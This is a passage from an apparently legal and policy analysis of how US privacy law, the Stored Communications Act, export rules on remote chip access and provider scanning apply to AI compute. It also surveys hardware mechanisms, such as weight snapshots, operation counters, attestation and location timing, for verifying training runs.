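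Kerr seems right that decoding data is a separate question from obtaining it. But a cloud customer can accept this and still win, because *Warshak* protected ordinary emails that NuVox could have read. If the government needs a warrant to get the files, the customer doesn't need encryption to have a constitutional claim. Encryption still matters a lot in practice, because a provider without the key has nothing readable to give the police.

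*Chatrie*, decided after Lu wrote, strengthens the same part of her argument. The Court did not rule on cloud files, but Justice Kagan's comparison of location records to emails and documents would make little sense if stored documents were unprotected. Even Justice Alito's dissent distinguished a person's files from facts about that person. Neither opinion made protection depend on encryption.

In 2021 the Seventh Circuit gave internet records less protection than phone location records, reasoning that people generate internet records by their own actions, whereas a phone logs its location automatically. Lu argues that a customer who chooses encryption also acts deliberately, and that this choice shows a wish for privacy. *Chatrie* makes her argument easier to defend, because Kagan refused to treat Chatrie's choice to switch on Location History as a surrender of privacy. But the case slightly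 weakens Lu's claim that usage metrics are unprotected, because it narrows the doctrine she relies on.

### Contract terms

Prosecutors sometimes argue that customers give up any claim to privacy when they accept a cloud provider's terms of service. Lu, drawing on cases collected by Kerr, finds that courts are divided on this argument.

A federal court in California held in *United States v. Bohannon* (2020) that a man had consented to Microsoft's search of his OneDrive folders. Microsoft's terms allowed it to open private folders and disclose their contents if it believed in good faith that this was necessary to enforce its rules. A Minnesota appeals court found that a Dropbox customer had no Fourth Amendment rights in his files, partly because he had broken Dropbox's terms by uploading child abuse images. The state's supreme court upheld the result on other grounds.

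In *Warshak*, NuVox's contract also allowed it to access and use subscribers' information, but the Sixth Circuit thought that subscribers kept their privacy, just as hotel guests do when cleaners can enter their rooms. A Kansas federal court reached a similar result for a Facebook account in 2018, noting that Facebook's terms described users as owners of their content and did not clearly warn them that it would look for crimes and report them. In 2014, a New York court comparing two companies' policies found consent where the policy made clear that the company would actively help the police, but not where the policy mentioned law enforcement only in passing.

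The terms of the three big cloud companies leave customers in control of their data, and Lu finds nothing in them saying that the provider will monitor content for the police. Under the reasoning of *Warshak* and the New York court, customers probably don't give up their rights by accepting these terms. The government would point to the companies' acceptable-use policies, which ban illegal activity. Amazon's policy also reserves a right to investigate violations, which resembles the terms in *Bohannon*.

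Courts that discount a cloud provider's terms of service often stress that hardly anyone reads them. That is true of people who open free storage accounts, but a firm that rents thousands of chips usually has lawyers and may negotiate its own contract. If it agreed to a clear clause that allowed the provider to inspect its training runs for the authorities, a court could easily find real consent. The result should be different if a law forced every provider to insert the clause, because customers would have no choice. Judge Kanne rejected a similar argument that residents had consented to data collection by Naperville's smart meters.

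### The Stored Communications Act

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986 because it doubted that the Constitution would protect data held by third parties. The Congressional Research Service quotes a Senate report's warning that such data "may be subject to no constitutional privacy protection". The Act applies to companies that offer communication services, such as email, or computer storage and processing to the public, so it covers ordinary cloud providers. It does not cover a company that trains models on its own machines for its own use.

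Section 2703 of the Act determines which legal order the government needs:

| Data | Order required by the Act | Likely Fourth Amendment protection |
|---|---|---|
| **Account data**, such as name, address, payment details, network addresses, session times and type of service | Subpoena | None |
| **Usage metrics**, such as power readings and traffic patterns | Court order, based on specific facts showing relevance to a criminal investigation | None for simple totals, unsettled for months of detailed readings |
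| **Content**, such as files, emails and model weights | Warrant, or in many cases a subpoena or court order with notice to the customer | Warrant required |

The line between account data and usage metrics is unclear for AI computing. When Congress put "session times and durations" and "types of service" on the list of records the government can subpoena, it had telephone calls and internet log-ins in mind. An investigator could argue that these terms cover the hours a customer rented and the kind of chip. They hardly cover second-by-second power readings, so the government would need a court order for those, of the kind prosecutors used to get Timothy Carpenter's phone records.

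The Act protects content less than the courts now do. It still allows the government to obtain many stored files without a warrant if it notifies the customer, and a court can delay the notice. Since *Warshak*, federal prosecutors have generally used warrants for content, and the large providers require them. In 2016 the House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 to add a warrant requirement for content to the Act, but the bill failed in the Senate.

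The Act's definition of protected content covers material that a customer sends to the provider and material "created by means of computer processing" of what the customer sent. A model's weights fit this definition because they result from processing the customer's training data, even though the customer never uploaded them. The protection applies only if the provider has no authority to read the material for purposes other than storage or processing. A cloud company that promises not to use its customers' data meets this condition. A chatbot company that trains new models on its users' conversations might not, and its users would then have to rely on the Constitution or another part of the Act.

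Investigators already use warrants for chatbot conversations. The Congressional Research Service describes a child exploitation case in which federal agents knew a suspect only by an online username. The suspect had told an undercover investigator about asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*, and had shared the answer. In September 2025 the agents got a warrant that identified the unknown user by the prompts and responses, and required OpenAI to disclose the account's names, session histories and network addresses. That warrant was narrow because very few people could have had the same exchange. A warrant for everyone who had asked a model about some dangerous chemical would also cover many students and novelists.

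The Act would hinder an AI regulator more than the police. A court order for usage metrics requires an ongoing criminal investigation, and a warrant requires probable cause of a crime. Training a model with more than 10^26 operations is not a crime, so a state agency that wanted to know who had done it could get neither. A statute could let the agency issue subpoenas, but under the Act these would reach only account data and perhaps hours of use. The Act therefore protects simple usage totals from the regulator, even though the Constitution probably does not.

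The Act forbids companies that serve the public from volunteering customer records to a government body, with exceptions such as the customer's consent or an emergency that threatens life. An agency rule requiring cloud companies to report large training runs might therefore conflict with the Act unless Congress authorised it or customers agreed to the reporting in their contracts. Contract terms may matter more under the Act than under the Fourth Amendment. Enforcement is weaker, however, since a court will not exclude evidence merely because the government broke the Act. The customer must usually sue for damages instead.

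Justice Department guidance from 2017 advises prosecutors to seek a business customer's data from the business itself, not its cloud provider, unless that would harm the investigation. The business can then object before it hands anything over, which Miller could not do with his bank records. Moving the data abroad would not avoid the Act, since a 2018 amendment requires providers subject to American law to produce data they control wherever they store it.

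### Rules on knowing and reporting customers

Federal rules on cloud customers have so far focused on foreigners. The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal would have required providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks do, and to report those customers' large training runs. Investigators could already obtain most of the details in those reports with a subpoena, but the proposal would have let the government learn of a training run without having to suspect anyone.

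The proposal seems never to have become law, and Lu still described it as a draft in autumn 2025. The reporting part lost its basis when President Trump revoked President Biden's AI order. The identification part also rested on an order that Trump issued in January 2021, so a later administration could revive it without a new executive order.

Export controls have since become the main source of such rules. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses sensitive exports, took the position in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. It repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could therefore lawfully rent them in Malaysia, for instance.

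Under the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a cloud provider that risked aiding a violation was expected to ask whether the customer meant to export the finished model, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

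A narrower rule has applied since 15 January 2026 to sales of chips such as NVIDIA's H200 to China. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes it as a relaxation, because the bureau now considers applications case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. In return, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the seller must describe how the buyer checks its customers' identities and give the bureau a list of intended remote users in certain countries, including Belarus, China and Cuba. These disclosures come close to a customer report, but only sellers who want a licence must make them.

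The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents it as a way to bring remote access into line with the limits on shipping chips. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) Under the rule, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to supply a "significant" amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or to a company whose parent is headquartered in one of those places.

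"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the bureau's measure of computing speed (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). An NVIDIA H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. At 40% of peak speed, that many H100s would need about ten years to perform 10^26 operations and about one year to perform 10^25. The rule therefore covers customers far smaller than the developers that California and New York regulate. Operators must also add up the chips in linked data centres, so they cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work between buildings.

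The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires data centres and chip exporters to know their customers. They must perform "robust due diligence", including on whether anyone in an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls the customer. They can't avoid this duty by not asking, because "knowledge" in export law includes being aware of a high probability and deliberately ignoring the signs. A data centre that was already supplying such customers before the rule has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue.

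The rule does not appear to create a general duty to report customers to the government. The reporting requirement in the bureau's summary covers sales of chips to American-owned companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. These sales can avoid a new licence requirement if the seller reports them. The government would still learn about many Chinese customers, because a data centre that applies for a licence has to explain whom it intends to serve.

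Checking ownership and counting chips require only account data and usage metrics. The exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that people see online, is harder to administer because an operator who relies on it has to know what the customer's chips are doing. The operator could accept the customer's word or study the usage pattern, but it cannot inspect the model if the customer uses confidential computing.

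Constitutional objections to these rules are weak, mainly because of whom the rules cover. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican suspect's homes in Mexico. In 2020 the Court said more broadly that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution. A Beijing company that rents chips in Malaysia could hardly challenge a demand for its records in an American court. The bureau's summary also refers to overseas data centres, so the rule would not obviously apply to a provider that bought its chips in the United States for a data centre in Virginia.

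Heim and colleagues wanted to extend record-keeping to American customers whose computing reaches frontier levels. Under *Miller*, Congress could probably require providers to keep such records and report each customer's name and the chips and hours used, if it also amended the Stored Communications Act. Requiring providers to open customers' files to see what the customers' models could do would be much harder to defend. Lu argues that courts might then treat the providers as government agents, whose searches would have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment.

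## When does a company's own scanning count as a government search?

The Fourth Amendment restricts a cloud company's scanning of its customers' files only if the company is acting for the government. Courts have worked out when that happens mostly in cases about child sexual abuse images, which companies find in the millions.

Federal law (18 U.S.C. § 2258A) requires online companies to report any apparent abuse images they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a clearing house that receives public money and forwards the reports to police. The law does not require companies to look for the images. In *United States v. Blocker* (2026), Judge Frank Easterbrook thought this mattered because it "leaves in private hands the choice whether to search".

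### Tests for a government agent

The Supreme Court's main guidance comes from *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989). The answer depends on "the degree of the Government's participation in the private party's activities", as quoted in Lexipol's *Is Non-Governmental AI Searching a Private Search?* Federal rules required railways to test crews for drugs and alcohol after serious accidents and allowed them to test after some lesser incidents. The Court applied the Fourth Amendment to both kinds of test. Even the optional tests were not purely private, because the rules overrode state laws and union contracts that might have prevented them, gave the regulator a right to the results, and did not let workers refuse. The Court then upheld the tests as reasonable without a warrant because they served rail safety.

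Lower courts have turned this guidance into several tests, which Lu sorts by region. The Fifth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits ask whether the government knew of the search and went along with it, and whether the searcher meant to help the government or to serve its own ends. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits treat a company as an agent if it meets any one of three conditions:

- **Function:** it performed a task that belongs to the state.
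- **Compulsion:** the government made it search.
- **Connection:** it cooperated closely with officials in the search.

Courts have nearly always treated companies that scan for child sexual abuse images as private actors. In *United States v. Bebris* (2021), the Seventh Circuit accepted a brief statement from Facebook that it had an independent business reason for monitoring its platform. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the Sixth Circuit found that the government had not compelled Google to scan, because Google had to report abuse images but no law required it to look for them.

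Adam Blocker had a better argument than most that a company's scanning was a government search, because Dropbox had promised to tell NCMEC about abuse images on its servers and NCMEC had agreed in return to supply software for detecting them. Judge Easterbrook was still doubtful. He wrote that FedEx routinely tells federal drug agents about drugs it finds in parcels, and that courts routinely treat its searches as private. Dropbox also had a commercial motive to scan, since customers might leave a service known for distributing such images.

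Lu objects that these tests rely on the company's own account of its motives, and that many employees with different motives may take part in one decision to scan. The objection is fair, because almost any firm can sign a statement that illegal material is bad for business. The motive test therefore rarely leads to a finding that a company's scan was a government search. In practice, a company's best protection against that finding is that no law requires it to search.

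### Opening a file that nobody has viewed

When a private search turns up evidence, police may repeat it without a warrant but may not go further. The Supreme Court set this limit in two cases. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), a firm received boxes of film by mistake, read the explicit labels and called the FBI, whose agents watched the films on a projector. That was a new search, because the labels had only suggested what the films showed. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), FedEx employees opened a damaged package, found bags of white powder and called a drug agent. The agent could reopen the package because there was a "virtual certainty" that he would learn nothing more than the employees had told him.

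Modern companies rarely look at each file. Google's trained reviewers view a suspicious image and, if it appears to show abuse, store its hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from the file. When another customer uploads a file with the same hash, Google can report it without anyone opening it. The courts disagree about whether police may then open the file:

| Case | What the company had done | What officials opened | Warrant needed? |
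|---|---|---|---|
| *Ackerman* (10th Cir. 2016) | AOL matched one attachment | The email and all four attachments | Yes |
| *Reddick* (5th Cir. 2018) | Microsoft matched the files | The matched files | No |
| *Miller* (6th Cir. 2020) | Google matched the files | The matched files | No |
| *Wilson* (9th Cir. 2021) | Google matched the files | The matched files | Yes |
| *Maher* (2d Cir. 2024) | Google matched the file | The matched file | Yes |
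| *Gasper* (Wisconsin, 2026) | Snapchat matched a video | The matched video | No |
| *Lowers* (4th Cir. 2026) | Google matched 156 files and viewed 31 | At least three of the other 125 | Yes |
| *Brillhart* (11th Cir. 2026) | Google matched one file and viewed three | All four | No |

Lu groups *Ackerman* with *Wilson*, but *Ackerman*'s holding is narrower. NCMEC opened an email and three attachments that AOL had not examined, any of which might have been innocent, so the case leaves open how the Tenth Circuit would rule if officials opened only the matched file. The opinion, written by Neil Gorsuch when he was an appeals judge, also treated NCMEC as part of the government.

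One of the two fullest arguments is Judge Stephanie Thacker's opinion for the Fourth Circuit in *United States v. Lowers* (2026), in which she compared a digital file to a sealed envelope. Google's program had produced a string of characters that did not describe the picture, whereas the detective saw the picture itself. Google's reviewers had looked at a stranger's copy, but she reasoned that this could not reduce Nico Lowers's privacy in his own.

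Judge Kevin Newsom, writing for the Eleventh Circuit in *United States v. Brillhart* (2026), answered that a hash is unlike the labels in *Walter* because a program computes it from every bit of the file. He reasoned that a match therefore shows that a person has already seen and classified the file, so an officer who opens it learns nothing important that Google did not know. Newsom added that a computer comparing hashes is probably less likely to confuse two images than a person looking at them.

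Newsom's argument is stronger when the match is exact and someone has proved it reliable. He overstates it by writing that the hash *is* the content, since nobody can rebuild a picture from 32 characters, but a hash can identify a picture without containing it. Thacker is more convincing on the details. The government had offered no evidence about the accuracy of Google's program, and she refused to rely on findings from other trials. A Google employee's affidavit had mentioned "very similar" images as well as exact copies. Some programs are built to match pictures despite small changes such as cropping or resizing, and their matches need more proof. A reviewer may also have misjudged the original image. Thacker cited a 2024 Ninth Circuit case in which Facebook reported two images after a match, but when an FBI agent opened them, they did not meet the legal definition.

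Defendants who win this argument have seldom benefited. Lowers's conviction stood because police found the evidence against him months later, after he had moved to another state and consented to a search of his phone. In August, in *United States v. Braun*, the Seventh Circuit restored evidence from a Wisconsin home even though an agent had opened matched images without a warrant. The government did not dispute that this was unlawful, according to Law.co's *United States v. Peter J. Braun* (2026), which reproduces the opinion. The court found probable cause without the agent's descriptions of the images, relying on the companies' record of accuracy, an incriminating file name, and an earlier report that Braun had chatted online with young girls.

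An officer can usually avoid the problem by asking for a warrant first. Devin's Digest (2026) reports that in May another appeals court held that matches supported probable cause even though officers had viewed none of the files. The most useful point in these cases for AI is that probable cause requires only a fair probability, while opening a file without a warrant requires near certainty.

### Petitions to the Supreme Court

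Michael Gasper has asked the Supreme Court to settle the disagreement. Snapchat's software flagged a video in his account, and according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly awaited decision SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026), nobody at Snapchat or NCMEC watched it before the police did. Wisconsin's highest court allowed the viewing in January. Courthouse News reported that Justice Rebecca Dallet agreed the evidence was admissible but thought the investigator had gone beyond Snapchat's search. The Supreme Court's docket, *Michael Joseph Gasper, Petitioner v. Wisconsin* (2026), listed the petition for the justices' conference of 28 September. Wisconsin opposes review, arguing that the prosecution is unfinished and that suppressing the video would not change it, according to Mealey's *Wisconsin Opposes High Court Review In Snapchat CyberTip Search Dispute* (2026).

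Blocker's petition, filed on 2 October, concerns consent. Easterbrook did not decide whether Dropbox was a government agent. He upheld the trial judge's finding that Blocker had agreed to the search, because Dropbox's terms allowed it to examine files and disclose them for listed purposes. The courts in *Warshak*, *Maher* and *Lowers* had given such terms less weight, partly because the terms said only that a company "may" look. Easterbrook compared that wording to a householder telling police "You may search my house", which is consent whether or not they go in.

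Fidell, Hardwicke and colleagues (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, argue that *Chatrie* has undermined this reasoning, because Okello Chatrie had also authorised Google to keep his data and the Court still protected it. At a minimum, they want the Court to send the case back. The government can reply that police approached Google in *Chatrie*, whereas Dropbox found the images itself and volunteered them. That difference is real, but it does more to show that the search was private than that Blocker consented to a government search.

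### When a classifier raises the flag

No court has decided how these rules apply to an AI provider's scanning. Suppose a chatbot company's classifier, a program that estimates how likely a prompt is to request something prohibited, flags a customer who seems to be designing a weapon. If the company built the classifier to enforce its own rules, the scan is very probably a private search. Cloud companies could argue the same about scanning training jobs, since their terms prohibit illegal uses. But Lu points out that those companies do not publicly inspect what their customers train, so a firm that began doing so just after a new law took effect would struggle to call it an independent business decision.

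If an employee has read the flagged prompt and sent it on, police may read the same text under either side's reasoning. If nobody has read it, even Newsom's opinion gives police little support. His argument depends on a Google employee having once looked at an identical file, and in a footnote he left open whether a private search must involve a human at all. Newly written prompts and newly generated images have no earlier copies, so a hash library cannot recognise them.

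The error rates are also very different. Newsom cites a figure of 1 in 9.2×10^18 for the chance that two different files share a hash. Suppose a company checks 100 million files a day against a library of 10 million hashes, which makes 10^15 comparisons. The expected time between accidental matches is:

9.2×10^18 ÷ 10^15 = 9,200 days, or about 25 years.

If a classifier checked 100 million prompts a day and wrongly flagged one lawful prompt in a thousand, it would raise about 100,000 false alarms a day. If 1,000 of that day's prompts were criminal and it caught them all, only about one flag in a hundred would be correct. These numbers are illustrative, and the hash figure does not cover programs that accept near matches or people who deliberately construct a false match. But a classifier would need to be thousands of times more accurate to approach the "virtual certainty" that *Jacobsen*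 requires.

The flagged material may also be lawful. Possessing an abuse image is usually a crime in itself, so a correct match identifies contraband, but a question about a toxin may be innocent, and the text alone often won't show whether it is. An officer who opened the conversation could therefore read a lot that the customer had every right to keep private, even if the classifier had labelled the topic correctly.

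Companies increasingly have one AI model review what another has flagged, and the reviewing model can write a description of what it read. Such a description would answer Thacker's complaint that a hash describes nothing, but it would not satisfy her rule, which requires that "someone visually inspects" the file before the police do. Under Newsom's approach, a court would have to decide whether a machine's reading can count as a private search, and then how often the machine is wrong. Lexipol, a company that provides policies and training to police, discusses *Gasper* under a title about AI searching. But Snapchat's program only compared a video with known files, so the case is weak authority for police who want to rely on a model's judgement of a new file.

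Police who receive an unreviewed flag should therefore apply for a warrant, and the flag alone may not be enough to get one. In *Braun* the government conceded that a report to NCMEC, by itself, does not justify searching the home linked to an internet address. A court that followed Thacker would also make prosecutors prove the classifier's reliability before police could rely on the company's search. The Sixth Circuit in *Miller* instead expected the defendant to disprove it. Few defendants could test a company's secret classifier, so the outcome would depend heavily on which side had to produce the evidence.

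A company can solve most of this by having an employee check each flag before reporting it. Lu warns that the company must then be careful, because a review that serves only to help the police makes the company look like their agent. The review would have an obvious business purpose if the reviewers also decided whether to close the account.

When a person at the company has reviewed material, police may look only at what that person reviewed unless they get a warrant. *Ackerman* shows the risk of opening everything that arrives with a report. If an employee read one prompt, police could not rely on that to read the customer's other conversations. For a training job, the provider may have seen only that thousands of chips were running in a pattern typical of training. Police could repeat that observation, subject to the Stored Communications Act, but opening the training data or the model's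 weights would be a new search.

### When the law requires the scan

If a statute ordered providers to scan prompts or training data, the scanning would be a government search. It would satisfy the Sixth Circuit's compulsion test and fall squarely within *Skinner*, and the company's business reasons for scanning would matter much less. Police could no longer defend a resulting flag as the product of a private search.

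The government could hardly get a warrant for a programme covering millions of customers whom nobody suspected, so it would need an exception to the warrant rule. *Skinner* shows that one is possible, but the railway tests in that case were meant to prevent accidents. Scanning that sends customers' names to the police looks much more like ordinary crime detection.

Congress can require less than this. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required providers to report certain foreign training runs they knew about, but not to search for them, and Lu thinks this would not have made them government agents. The Take It Down Act goes a little further by requiring some searching. When a victim reports an intimate image, a platform must remove it and make reasonable efforts to find and delete identical copies. The search mostly covers posts that users have already shared, and the platform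 does not have to tell the police about the copies.

A law that made companies heavily liable for customers' crimes but excused those that scanned would be harder to classify. No official would order a search, but few companies could risk refusing to scan. The Supreme Court's treatment of optional tests in *Skinner* suggests that such pressure can be enough to make the scanning a government search, particularly if the law also gives officials the results.

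### Scanning on the owner's own device

Provider scanning cannot reach someone who runs a downloaded model offline at home, but software on the machine itself could. In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to have iPhones compare photographs with a list of known abuse images before uploading them to iCloud, its storage service. Apple could have seen the matching pictures only after an account had about 30 matches, and an employee would then have checked them before any report to NCMEC. Security researchers and privacy groups objected that governments could demand additions to the list. Apple postponed the plan that September and abandoned it in December 2022.

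Apple's plan would probably have been a private search, since no law required it and the owner could avoid it by not using iCloud Photos. Because an Apple employee would have checked the pictures first, police could also have viewed the same pictures without a warrant, even under *Wilson*. If Congress had ordered every phone maker to run such scans, the government would have been searching the phones, which under *Riley* generally requires a warrant.

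The government's best defence of a compulsory scan would be the dog-sniff case, *Caballes*, because a program that reported only exact copies of known illegal images would come closer than any heat or power sensor to revealing only contraband. But owners could argue, relying on the GPS-tracker and front-porch cases, *Jones* and *Jardines*, that compulsory software physically intrudes on their computers. The government would reply that the software was already there when they bought the machine, like the beeper in *Karo*, although monitoring that beeper inside a home was still a search. An exact-match program would also never find newly generated images. A program that could find them would rely on guesses and would sometimes report lawful family photographs.

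In early 2026, legislators in Washington State and California proposed a similar idea for 3D printers. Their bills would make printers check designs for gun parts and refuse to print them. These checks would have the same problem as a prompt classifier, because an ordinary bracket can resemble part of a gun, and a user can alter a design or print it in pieces.

Whether such a device carries out a search depends on what happens after it finds a match. A printer that refuses a job without reporting it gives the government no information, so the Fourth Amendment probably has little bearing on it. The same would be true of a graphics card that stopped when it detected an abuse image, though its owner might object on free-speech grounds if it also blocked lawful pictures. If the law required the card to notify the police each time it stopped, officials would learn what the owner had tried to make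 inside the home, without a warrant or prior suspicion.

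## How could a chip report its own use?

A graphics card that reported to the police would have to measure something about its own work and prove remotely that the measurement was genuine. Hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions built into a chip or server that report or limit its use, usually rely on digital signatures for this proof. The chip signs each report with a private key, a secret number that even the owner should be unable to read. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this chip signed the report and that nobody has changed it since.

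NVIDIA's newer data-centre chips can already sign statements about their own software, and the company has begun to check where customers' chips are. No known chip can reliably prove how much training it has done.

### Snapshots of a model's weights

Much of the later work goes back to a design by Yonadav Shavit of Harvard. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model from DeepMind, Shavit proposed a way for governments to check large training runs without seeing the models or the data. It has four steps:

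1. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly pauses the work and copies the model weights in the chip's memory. With a large model, each copy is only the slice that this chip holds.
2. The owner stores the copy. The chip computes a hash of it and keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs the hash and sends it to a server that the inspectors trust.
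3. For every training run, the owner keeps a transcript, which includes the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the owner must produce a transcript of a run that would have led to those weights.

An inspector can't learn anything about the model from the hash alone, but the hash makes it hard for an owner to lie about how the model was trained. The data and settings almost completely determine the weights, so Shavit thought it plausible that an owner could not invent a harmless run that ended in the same weights. Inspectors could then learn how much compute a run used, what kind of data went into it and how well the finished model performed on tests.

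Inspectors can't simply repeat the run to check the transcript, because that would take as much computation as the original training and the results would not match exactly. They need a test that takes less computation, exposes false transcripts and keeps the data confidential. Shavit left finding one as an open research problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which rates twenty mechanisms for readiness, still placed cryptographic proof of training among the least mature in April 2026.

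Inspections look manageable for the largest runs. If a firm owns 100,000 H100 chips and each chip logs a snapshot about once every ten days, then by Shavit's estimate about 60 random inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run that went on to reach twice a limit of 1.27×10^26 operations. Few inspections are needed because performing that many operations in a month would occupy nearly half the firm's chips. A limit of 2.56×10^24 would require about 3,000 inspections a year.

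Shavit also estimated that catching runs of 10^25 operations anywhere in a world with 10 million fast chips would require inspectors to check about 232,000 chips a year. That would take 232 people if each checked a thousand. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. The world now has about twice as many leading AI chips as Shavit assumed, which would roughly double the work.

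AI chips also run climate models and other scientific programs, which the firmware cannot easily distinguish from training. Shavit accepted that owners would have to exempt some chips for the time being, so the scheme would rule out forbidden training only on the chips that an owner had agreed to have monitored.

### Counting operations

A simpler approach is for the chip to count its own work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a protected part of the chip that keeps a running total, signs it and sends it to a regulator or auditor. The total could be operations, energy or data moved to memory. One researcher the paper cites prefers clock cycles, the regular ticks that time a chip's work, because they are easy to count, hard to fake and roughly proportional to the operations used in training.

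A signed total proves how much one chip was used, but a run of 10^26 operations takes thousands of chips. To identify such a run, a regulator would have to add up the totals from all of them and know that the chips had worked on the same model.

NVIDIA's H100 already counts its operations, but a dishonest owner could tamper with the counters, as with the readings that Rahman and Tajdari used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes two designs that would be harder to tamper with. One would spread about 10,000 tiny security circuits across the chip, using less than 1% of an H100's transistors. The other would put a separate processor in a tamper-proof case to monitor everything that goes in and out. Neither has a working prototype. The paper quotes an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such features and another four years to spread them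 widely. If work began in January 2027, the features would become common sometime between about 2032 and 2035.

A counter can also enforce a limit without reporting anything. Under what O'Gara and colleagues call offline licensing, a regulator issues a licence, which is a signed file that lets one chip do a set amount of work. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the owner gets a new licence. Each licence has a serial number so that the owner can't use it twice or copy it to another chip. The regulator would learn only how much computing the owner had asked for. Intel already sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its processors.

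No counter can measure whether a computation is harmful. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, therefore sets limits only in units that hardware can meter, such as operations, running time or tokens (pieces of text). People, rather than the chip, would have to settle any claim of harm.

### Checking which software is running

Remote attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity and software. Intel's documentation describes the process for NVIDIA chips. The chip computes hashes of its firmware and settings and signs the hashes. An NVIDIA service then compares them with reference values for the approved versions. A match shows that the chip is genuine and its firmware is unaltered.

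Attestation is mainly useful for making a chip's other reports believable, because a regulator can check that the program measuring the chip's use is the one it approved. A firmware match does not show what the chip is computing, since approved firmware can run either a chatbot or a weapons simulation.

Attestation could reveal more when combined with confidential computing. Heim and colleagues hoped this would let customers prove particular facts about a job. For example, the protected hardware might check the training data against a list of forbidden documents and sign the result. O'Gara and colleagues list the obstacles to doing this across thousands of chips as open research questions. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), current hardware can protect a model's weights from theft, but most hardware does not yet support complete governance through the chip.

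### Locating a chip by timing signals

In a location check, a server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge and times how long the chip's signed reply takes to arrive. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of the round trip. A chip that answers a landmark in Singapore within 3 milliseconds must be within about 300 kilometres of it. A reply from Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. Using several landmarks narrows the area further, and their operator learns nothing about the chip's work.

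*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains that timing a chip's replies can prove that it is near a given place more reliably than that it is not. An owner can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. A slow reply may therefore come from a smuggled chip or from an honest data centre with a poor connection. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume that slow replies come from smuggled chips, but this would penalise the honest data centre. The 2026 paper also adapts the method to rented chips that offer no attestation, by identifying each chip from its physical characteristics instead of a secret key. This gives a weaker guarantee and works best when the company hosting the chip cooperates.

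Timing checks are the most developed of these mechanisms. In December 2025 NVIDIA announced optional software for monitoring large groups of its chips, and in May 2026 it released the software as Fleet Intelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said it would require the software at all "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) outside the United States, but did not say when. The software monitors more than 100,000 chips, about half a percent of the world's leading AI chips.

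Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, that such location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not always enough to tell Singapore from the Malaysian city across the strait.

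Besides location, Fleet Intelligence collects data on how the chips are used. A program on each server sends NVIDIA's cloud service the chips' workload, memory traffic, power draw, temperature and the state of the links between them, according to Converge Digest. Rahman and Tajdari used readings much like these to tell training from other work with 98% accuracy. Fleet Intelligence, which NVIDIA requires as a check against smuggling, could therefore show what kind of work a customer is doing if it takes readings often enough. NVIDIA has published the program's code, so customers can see what it sends.

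### Limiting how many chips work together

Limiting the fast connections that chips use to exchange results would also limit training. O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to do this. A manufacturer could sell chips in fixed groups that communicate quickly only among themselves. Or each chip could check the digital identity of neighbouring chips and connect to no more than a set number. A regulator could raise that number for an approved customer.

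Encrypting the traffic would help enforce a limit, because a chip without the right key could not read the data. The H100 can encrypt data it exchanges with its server's main processor, but encrypting the fast links between chips would probably need extra hardware.

Even without a cap on cluster size, a regulator could use a trustworthy record of which chips were connected to work out which counters to add together. But chips in large clusters fail regularly, so owners must be able to replace them. Developers are also getting better at training models across separate sites with slower connections. If that becomes efficient, capping the size of each cluster will do much less to limit the size of a model.

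### What each mechanism reveals

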